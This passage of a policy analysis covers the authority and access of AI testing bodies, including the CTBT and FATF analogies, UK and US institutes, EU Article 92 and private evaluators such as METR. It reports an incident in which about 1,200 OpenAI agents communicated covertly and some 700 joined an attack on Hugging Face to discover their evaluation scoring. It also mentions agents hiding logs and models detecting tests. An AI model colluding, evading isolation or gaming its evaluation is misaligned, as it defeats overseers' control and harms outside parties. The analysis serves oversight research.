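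The Preparatory Commission's legal future is uncertain, but its position is fairly secure for now. The signatories pay assessed contributions, so it doesn't depend on donations for its core work. They have also spent a great deal on equipment that would be expensive to abandon. Several governments that refuse to ratify the treaty still want the data. The United States pays the largest share of the budget, although for years it declined to fund preparations for on-site inspections.

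The Commission also sends its measurements and technical analysis to the signatories and leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This makes its data easier to accept, since no government has to submit to its verdict. An AI testing body could do something similar by publishing what a model did under stated conditions and leaving regulators to decide whether that is acceptable. This would be harder with AI, because competent observers agree less about an AI agent's behaviour than about a seismic wave.

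Being provisional weakens the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna. Because the Commission is meant to be temporary, it normally limits professional staff to seven years, so it keeps losing people who know the system well. It can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Members can also stop sending it monitoring data. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed several people and released radiation. Within days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting, and a Russian official pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. The Commission could report that the transmissions had stopped, but it couldn't make Russia resume them.

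That is roughly how far a body can get without binding law when its members pay regularly and find it useful. It can work well for decades, but a member can still withhold information when others most want it.

### The Financial Action Task Force and its expiry dates

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments created it in 1989 without a treaty, and its secretariat is at the OECD in Paris. For 30 years the FATF had only fixed-term mandates, which members kept renewing, eventually for eight years at a time. Ministers made the mandate open-ended in 2019.

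By then, around 200 countries and territories had committed themselves to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), though fewer than 40 governments were members. Banks ask new customers for proof of identity partly because of FATF rules.

The main reason is that ignoring the FATF is expensive. Teams from other countries examine how well each country applies the rules and publish the results. Countries with serious failings may go on a public list, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the FATF's "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The exact size of the effect is debatable because listed countries often have other problems, but finance ministers behave as if it is large.

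Banks and governments had another reason to expect the FATF's rules to outlast the expiry date of its mandate. Its members, the governments of the main financial centres, kept strengthening its powers. They added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2005 the UN Security Council urged all states to follow its recommendations.

A mandate's length on paper can be a poor indicator of its security. Companies and governments care about whether members will renew the mandate and what happens to those who ignore the body. The FATF's members renewed its mandate, and those who ignored it faced consequences. The AI network still can't impose serious consequences on a developer that ignores its guide.

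Many of the countries that had to follow the FATF's rules had no vote on them, and some charities lost their bank accounts because banks found it easier to drop them than to check them. The FATF had plenty of authority in the sense that others complied, but it was less clear that it had a right to their compliance.

### What changed at the British and American institutes in 2025

Britain and the United States founded the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, neither with its own statute. The British institute was part of a government department, and the American one was part of NIST and followed from an executive order by President Biden. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to give the American institute a basis in law before the end of the year, but Congress did not. Even companies that the institute tested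 wanted it to be more permanent, though they may also have hoped that a friendly federal tester would spare them stricter state rules.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks. In February, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

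The new names attracted most of the attention, but a government can change a body's name and its work independently. The two governments' announcements allow a comparison.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work that continued | Tests for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Tests for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, voluntary agreements with developers |
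| New or stronger emphasis | Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse images, with a new team shared with the Home Office | Foreign AI systems, possible hidden backdoors, resisting foreign regulation of American companies |
| Subject to avoid | Freedom of speech | Regulation and "censorship" in the name of safety |
| Staff | Announcement mentioned no cuts | Director had left before the renaming |
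| Money | Announcement gave no new budget | Announcement gave no new budget |

Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible for the institute, said that its work would not change, and what it did afterwards largely supports this. In July 2025, it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. This is clearly "safety" research in the old sense. Its staff also continued to study how well chatbots can change people's political views.

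The British institute's funding is less secure than its size suggests. In 2023, the government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed that much. A minister decides whether it has met that condition, so the funding is in effect voluntary.

The American changes went further. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, a task closer to trade negotiation than to testing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked the center to check whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's views or censored their answers. That September, the center published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their performance, their security and how often they repeated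 misleading Chinese government narratives.

These findings may well be right, and a government that buys AI systems has good reason to want them. But the institute's host asked for this comparison and wanted a particular kind of answer, so a government in Jakarta or Brasília choosing between American and Chinese models has some reason to look for a second opinion. This is the loss of authority abroad that one would expect when an institute depends on one government.

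Uncertainty over the two institutes' names and mandates didn't stop the largest developers from cooperating with them, at least in the first year, although the developers could still withdraw access to their models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how American and British government testers had found weaknesses in their systems, which the companies then fixed. Perhaps the companies valued the testers' skill, or wanted to stay on good terms with the two governments. Either motive would explain why the institutes' expertise seems to have protected them more than their legal position did.

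It is too early to tell whether the quality of the staff has changed. A director's departure is public, but the more important loss might be engineers who read the news in February 2025 and took other jobs without public notice.

### When insecurity is useful

The strongest counterargument is that some bodies should have insecure mandates. A body that must seek renewal every few years has to show what it has done, and its members have a natural occasion to change its task. The FATF took on terrorist financing and later the spread of weapons of mass destruction while its mandate was still fixed-term. A permanent body might have adapted too, but it would have had less need to.

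Permanence can protect a useless organisation. The UN's Trusteeship Council supervised territories on their way to self-government, and it suspended its work in 1994 after the last one, Palau, became independent. The council still exists because abolishing it would require an amendment to the UN Charter. Its survival hardly matters, since it costs almost nothing. The zombie organisations in Gray's study are more worrying, because they still hold meetings, employ people and occupy a place that a better organisation might fill. Barnett and Finnemore likewise observe that international organisations often fail repeatedly without being punished or closed.

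An AI body could become useless faster than most other bodies. Regulators may learn very little about the agents of 2026 from a 2024 testing method, and permanent staff who had built their reputation on that method would be reluctant to say so.

Periodic renewal improves a body only if those who renew its mandate care about the quality of its work. A testing body may lose its mandate for doing its job well, for example if it finds a dangerous fault in a model made by the largest company in its most powerful member state. Annual renewal by a single government would therefore mostly teach staff to be careful about whom they offend.

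A longer term would reduce this problem, especially if members had to decide on renewal at least a year before the term ended, so that staff and companies knew in advance whether the body would continue. The review could also use evidence that outsiders can check. In a 2026 brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record to tell a temporary slump from real decline. For an AI tester, the review should also consider how many models it examined before release and whether anyone acted on its findings, because a body could meet on schedule without examining any models.

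## How do state, intergovernmental and private bodies get access to frontier models?

Outsiders who examine a frontier model nearly always need its developer's consent. The European Union is the main exception, because since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. No treaty gives an international body a similar power. A government's testers may also need the goodwill of the country where the developer is based, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in September 2026.

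### What each level of access shows

The lowest level of access is public use. Anyone with an account can show that a model gave a dangerous answer, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that the model won't give one, because a more skilled user might have got the answer. The examiner usually can't tell whether the refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter. The developer may also have changed the system between tests.

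Early access lets an examiner test a model before release, when the developer can still fix a fault or postpone the launch. This only helps if there is enough time, since a two-week test can't influence a launch that is five days away. The developer may also keep working on the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

An examiner who has a version without safeguards can measure what the model is able to do, including what the developer currently blocks. This matters because someone might steal the model or get around the safeguards. In December 2026, AISI reported such tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both solved "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that had taken the institute five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity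 test* (2026). AISI called the results a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. But the network had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

To judge a model's safeguards, an examiner needs them switched on and needs to know how they work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the scores from its classifiers, which are filters that estimate how harmful an exchange is. If a tester rewords a request and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows that the new wording is closer to getting past the filter, which a refusal alone would not show.

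Reasoning records are the text that many models write while working on a task, before they answer. They can help an examiner tell whether a model made a mistake or acted deliberately. If an agent deletes a log file, for example, its reasoning may show whether it was freeing disk space or hiding what it had done. The records are useful evidence but not proof, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what caused its behaviour.

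A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. An examiner who has them can retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities appear, or study its internal activity for signs that it can tell a test from real use. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers rarely let the weights leave their own computers. Examiners can do some of this work on the developer's premises, but the developer can then watch what they try.

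Internal documents and staff interviews are mainly useful for judging the company. They can show what its engineers knew, whether they followed the company's own rules, and how many similar incidents there have been. An examiner with the weights but no documents could understand a model very well and still know nothing about how the developer supervises it, such as whether a manager ignored a warning.

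### Invitations and voluntary agreements

When access depends on a developer's invitation, the developer decides who can examine the model, what they can see and for how long. The contract can also give the developer a say over what examiners publish. Examiners' main protection is that they can refuse bad terms and say publicly that they did, unless they have already signed a confidentiality agreement.

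A voluntary agreement with a government is usually more stable than one with a small non-profit, because a company has more to lose from offending a government, but the company can still refuse access. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a committee of British MPs found that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee considered this a breach of what developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit, and asked the next government to name any that had refused.

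The British government has been reluctant to say which models it tests. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A hospital choosing an AI system therefore can't learn much from the absence of a British test report, because the model may have done badly or AISI may never have seen it.

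Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of the unreleased models at AISI would reveal companies' plans, and a detailed result on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. But under this kind of arrangement, both the developer and the government can limit publication.

### The European Union's legal power

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement. The Commission can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission's AI Office must first consult a board of member states.

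The European Commission may ask for access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code, and it may appoint independent experts to examine the model. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, and a final judgment might take years.

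The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 by December 2026, four months after the power took effect. That is a short time, since for an ordinary compliance question the Commission would have to request documents first. The power may be useful even without a formal case, because the risk of a large fine gives a developer more reason to cooperate with informal requests from the AI Office. But nobody yet knows how much access an evaluation would give in practice. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or reasoning records by name, so a developer could dispute a request for either.

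A bigger weakness is that the Act mainly covers models that a developer has already put on the EU market. According to recital 97, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could probably use a powerful model in its own laboratory for months, or offer it only to American customers, without giving the Commission a clear right to examine it.

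The Commission also has to protect trade secrets and source code, so the public would probably see only part of any evaluation. But the developer couldn't choose the examiners or end the evaluation by withdrawing an invitation.

### A treaty right, and the UN panel's position

Under a treaty, states would promise to admit an international body's examiners and to make their companies cooperate. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors enter nuclear sites under similar agreements. A state could avoid inspections by not joining, and a member could delay one by arguing about procedure. The treaty would probably limit what the body could publish, because governments and companies would insist on protecting their secrets.

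No such treaty exists for frontier AI. The UN's scientific panel has no right to examine models, and it hasn't reported receiving access by invitation either.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also received Fable, a related model for general use, before its release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

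The US government has been taking more control over who can use frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order under which developers would voluntarily show certain models to the government before any other "trusted partner". The threshold for a model to be covered was classified.

Ten days after publishing the order, the US government used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The suspension also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports. It was temporary, but it showed how quickly the government could cut off foreign users.

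Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a committee of MPs that the institute did not have the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

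According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, De Zoete also wrote that AISI could still test a range of models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. This is a fair defence of the institute's usefulness, but the range did not include every important model, and the missing one had relaxed safeguards.

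The reasons for the gap are known only from press reports. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI while giving it to comparable American organisations, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the site had not independently verified the story. The 2024 complaint from MPs makes the "first time" claim doubtful, unless the claim covers only models from developers already cooperating.

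On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

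LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This is plausible because the American official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. But Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, and nobody has published the date of the request. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in late August, a few days before OpenAI began releasing it. The US government may have finished with Astra by then, or OpenAI may have understood the policy differently.

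The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day, Narayan, by then the minister for AI, said in a speech that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He said Britain had been working with the US government to "retain" its access, NDTV Profit reports. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost any access. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that Britain had lost access to more than the one model.

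The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement alone doesn't show that those two companies had resumed sharing their models, or that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The December results are better evidence that OpenAI had resumed sharing, since the institute would almost certainly have needed the company's help to test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

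### What another government can withhold

AISI had money, skilled staff and a good working relationship with Anthropic, but it still did not get access to a major model. Its agreements were with companies and did not bind the American government. If Politico's account is right, the government didn't need to issue a legal order in September. A company that had received one in June had good reason to follow a request.

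The American position is understandable. A model that finds security flaws might find them in American government systems, and the United States would want to fix those before another government's staff, even an ally's, use the model. The reported request was also only for Britain to wait, not for a permanent ban.

However, making testers wait long enough for access has the same effect as refusing it. If a company has a model ready four weeks before launch and American testers need three of those weeks, British testers who go after them would have one week to find faults and persuade the company to fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models on 22 September alone, and a company that releases models this often is unlikely to delay one for a second country's tests.

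Tests by a second government are especially useful when the first government may be lenient towards its own companies. They also catch faults that one team misses. If the US government did all the testing, other governments would have to trust a process they couldn't see. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that even American organisations on the left and right were asking the Trump administration to publish its AI security framework in September.

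Britain seems to have recovered its access through lobbying. Another country might not manage this, and Britain might have to do it again. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) had already warned that the American government could withdraw powerful models from use, affecting Britain's power, water and other critical networks.

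In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Even a law that required models to be tested before they were sold in Britain would not cover a model available only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was.

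A body with wider membership, such as a UN testing body with Chinese and Russian staff, would probably face stricter conditions than AISI, which belongs to the government of one of America's closest allies. In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could help governments that have no testers of their own, but what AISI can learn for them from American models will still depend on American consent.

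An international body could reduce the problem by testing on the developer's premises in the United States, so that the model never leaves the country. It could also agree to report flaws in American systems to the American government first. Neither measure would help if that government didn't want foreigners to know what the model could do.

Burnham also wants the G20 to agree in 2027 on principles for AI, including independent verification of how companies develop it (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A G20 agreement normally has no legal force, so it wouldn't settle who can refuse a test, but it could make refusing more embarrassing.

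### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They had much more access to the company's internal records than testers given early access to a model normally get.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Hugging Face could have learned of the attack from its own servers, but it would have had great difficulty working out the reason for it without OpenAI's internal records.

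METR published these findings in detail even though they embarrassed OpenAI, which is good evidence that the company didn't dictate the conclusions. OpenAI did influence the scope. Because of its one-week limit, the researchers could explain one incident well but couldn't tell how common such incidents were.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest this in court, but if the number is even roughly right, METR's inquiry covered a small part of the problem.

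The lawsuit could also lead to access that METR couldn't demand, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. This process is slow and usually begins after the damage, and much of the material may stay sealed. But OpenAI couldn't limit it to a single week simply by setting the terms of access.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, not only when there is an accident or a launch. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

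The pledges responded to a gap in testing before release. In a letter to the prime minister on 30 November, AISI warned that companies were using their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn about new abilities very late, according to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia. Testing that starts two weeks before a launch misses those months of internal use.

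In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, METR, will separately assess alignment and monitoring for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether safeguards would detect this.

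The other two, Transluce and Goodfire, will work more directly on OpenAI's own methods. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of alignment after training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

OpenAI gives evaluators deep access. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved at different stages of training, and they can talk to the engineers responsible. But OpenAI grants this access according to "what each evaluation needs", and presumably makes the final decision on what that is. It isn't clear whether an evaluator could publish a finding that the company considered confidential.

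OpenAI has carried out only part of its pledge so far. It has signed agreements and defined the work, but the first reports are still to come, and it described further "embedded engagements" as a longer-term plan. It is less clear how much of its pledge Anthropic has carried out.

Access may also be unreliable. OpenAI said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. It announced them while facing a lawsuit and close public attention, which gave it strong reasons to cooperate. An evaluator should probably ask for a contract that would still protect its access two years later, when public attention may have faded.

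Private evaluators have a practical advantage over a foreign government's institute in getting access to models. OpenAI agreed to show unreleased models to Apollo Research, which began in London, about two months after the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI not to share new models with AISI. Perhaps American officials worry less about a private evaluator under contract than about another state.

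Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks to design tests that most private evaluators couldn't write. An evaluator embedded in a company is better placed to find out whether the company notices when an agent misbehaves, but access alone doesn't make such an evaluator worthy of the public's trust.

### The four bases compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the record up to December 2026. The treaty row is hypothetical, and the EU row describes a legal power that the Commission has apparently not yet used.

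| Basis | Depth | Reliability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's invitation (METR, Apollo Research) | Potentially very deep, including internal records and staff, but only within the agreed scope | Low, because the developer can decline to renew it | Limited, because the developer chooses the examiner and the scope |
| Voluntary agreement with a government (AISI) | Deep for models, including versions without safeguards, but usually less so for company records | Medium, because the developer or its home government can withhold a model | Fairly strong towards the developer, weaker towards the examiner's own government |
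| Legal power (EU AI Act, Article 92) | Potentially deep, including source code, though developers may dispute the limits | High for models on the EU market, low for internal or US-only models | Strong towards the developer, because the Commission chooses the examiners |
| Treaty right (none for frontier AI) | Whatever the treaty allows | High while the developer's home state belongs and complies, otherwise none | Depends on who appoints the inspectors and whether a member can reject them |

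## What makes a non-governmental or multi-laboratory body legitimate?

Private evaluators may have more access to a frontier model than most governments do, but no voter or parliament chose them. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies are self-selected. Such bodies can still become legitimate if outsiders can check their work, but any that want to impose rules on others also need the backing of a public authority.

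### The right to be heeded, and belief in it

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for deciding whether a global institution has a right to be heeded. They thought it unreasonable to demand full justice or democracy, since almost no institution would qualify. Their standard has five parts:

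- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not commit serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights.
- It brings benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
- It is open enough for outsiders to check all this and to challenge its goals.

An institution doesn't need full marks on moral acceptability, benefit and integrity. The better it does on them, the stronger its claim.

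Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that make rules and attach consequences to breaking them. A group that only publishes research therefore has to meet a much lower standard than theirs and, like a university, does not need the consent of states.

In *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (2019), Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn, also political scientists, instead try to explain why an audience believes that an organisation uses its authority appropriately, whether or not the audience is right. They attribute this belief partly to how much authority the organisation has, how it makes decisions and what it achieves, and partly to what other people say about it. Few people study international organisations closely, so many take their cue from politicians or groups they already trust.

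A body can therefore have the right to set standards without people believing that it does. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter that is itself hostile to the large developers, reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has publicly described those developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. If that view spreads, a standards body run by the developers could lose much of its American audience before it publishes a standard, even if the standard is good.

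### Who founds, funds and governs them

The table compares the Forum and METR with two other private bodies. MLCommons writes tests for AI systems, and the Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities, charities and news organisations.

| | Frontier Model Forum | MLCommons | Partnership on AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (2023) | Technology companies and academics (2020) | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft (2016) | Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher (independent since 2023) |
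| Money | Member firms' fees | Mainly members' fees | Companies and foundations | Donations, with no payment from developers for evaluations |
| Who decides | Board of member firms | Founding board of five companies and one Harvard professor | Board with corporate and non-corporate directors | Its own board, on which developers have no vote |
| Outputs | Technical reports, research grants, confidential information-sharing | Speed and safety benchmarks | Guidance for developers and publishers | Evaluations and incident investigations |
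| Who is left out | Anyone who doesn't build frontier models | Open in principle, but fees and technical work deter small groups | Organisations that the partnership does not accept | Everyone outside the group, though it publishes its methods |

The Forum does well on benefit but badly on openness. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information that no state body could easily have collected from them, covering threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. But outsiders can't see what members share or whether anyone acts on it.

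It is also hard to tell whose interests the sharing serves. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies argue that copies may lack safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a deadly pathogen. US officials also estimate that the copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, so a member could sincerely support the work for the sake of either safety or profit.

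MLCommons is easier to check. Its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, grades chatbots on their answers to prompts in 12 categories of harm. MLCommons publishes the method but keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. This limits the damage a self-interested board could do. But the benchmark mostly tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, so a good grade is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do with access to a company's network.

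The Partnership on AI's broad membership has not always given it influence. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership was changing how its corporate members behaved. The partnership still had enough standing in February 2025 to be listed with governments and the UN as a supporter of the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*.

METR comes closest to independence, but it needs developers to grant it access, and it has accepted free model use and computing credits from them. Other research groups have had closer ties to developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI and gave the company most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score. Epoch AI later admitted that it should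 have been more open. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, but people who saw the score couldn't judge the conflict of interest.

### A self-regulator without a regulator

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need a stronger claim to legitimacy than any of these four. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The three companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

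The authority would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside tests before release, certify auditors and set the threshold that decides which models need an evaluation. According to a Chinese summary of the plan by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could thus set the threshold above which their competitors face higher costs.

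The planners' model is FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government oversight. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally belong to it by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, reviews its rules and can overturn its penalties. Directors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside. The reported plan leaves out the government oversight, and nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that breaks its rules. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, had already argued that such design choices would decide whether an AI version of FINRA worked.

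Even choosing advisers is awkward. The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's testing centre. The planners may never have approached them. Either would bring expertise, but METR would then find it harder to show that it was independent of the companies it evaluates.

### Expertise, speed and secrets

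A private body can hire people who have built frontier models, at salaries the UN couldn't pay. But people from the same few companies may share the same blind spots. If every developer trains its agents in a similar way, their engineers may all regard a dangerous habit as normal. Reviewers from universities or government institutes would help, as long as they could insist on answers to their questions.

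Private bodies also start quickly. The Frontier Model Forum had six members within a year and, unlike the UN's scientific panel, didn't have to negotiate its terms with governments first. But a private body that skips those negotiations has to persuade the same governments of its legitimacy afterwards.

Confidentiality is perhaps the best reason to have such bodies. An engineer will describe a near miss more frankly to a peer at another company than to a regulator who might fine them both. But confidentiality can also hide a failure to fix the fault. A sensible compromise would be for the body to publish the number and type of incidents and let a public official inspect the rest.

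Companies can sometimes cooperate when their governments don't. China's Alibaba sat on the founding board of MLCommons with Google and Nvidia. But Baidu, the first Chinese company in the Partnership on AI, left after less than two years, reportedly because of the cost. The Forum now helps its members against Chinese rivals, and companies can't share anything their governments forbid them to export. Private cooperation between the United States and China will probably work for ordinary benchmarks long before it works for dangerous capabilities.

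### Conflicts of interest and weak sanctions

The main objection to laboratory-run bodies is that members judge their own products and their competitors'. In the early 1970s, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private body that writes safety rules for boilers, received a question about a fuel cut-off device. An executive of the market leader, who was also vice-chairman of the committee responsible, had helped to draft the question, which was aimed at a new competitor's product. The society's official reply implied that the new device was unsafe, and the market leader's salesmen showed the reply to customers. In 1982, the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under competition law.

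Governments have interests too, as defenders of private bodies can point out. The American testing centre, for example, has instructions to guard its country's companies against foreign regulation. That is a reason to have several testers with different interests, not a reason to trust the companies. Independent directors and a ban on judging direct competitors would deal with much of the conflict of interest in private bodies.

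The lack of a public mandate matters a great deal once customers, insurers or courts start to treat a private standard as compulsory. Developers of open models would then have to follow rules that they had no part in writing and no elected government had approved. A mandate matters less for a group that only publishes findings, since anyone can ignore them.

Competition law also limits what developers can agree on. American courts usually judge shared safety standards by their effects on competition, and tend to accept them if the criteria are objective and the process is open. An agreement between rivals to delay their next models is legally riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. A statute could exempt such an agreement, preferably with a public agency supervising it, but then the body would no longer be purely private.

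Finally, a company can usually leave a private body if it dislikes a finding. The nuclear industry addressed this problem with outside help.

### How the nuclear operators' institute works

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

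Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced people from other companies' plants visits each plant for about two weeks. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and looks for the management failures behind individual mistakes. The plant's chief executive then receives a confidential report and a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

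Once a year, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations brings the chief executives of US nuclear utilities together in private and shows them how their plants compare. Executives who might ignore an engineer's complaint about a badly run control room would not ignore the disapproval of their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees found that the embarrassment of comparing badly in front of other executives was a powerful incentive.

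Reactor owners had good reason to care about each other's plants. The public was unlikely to distinguish careful companies from careless ones after another meltdown. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers.

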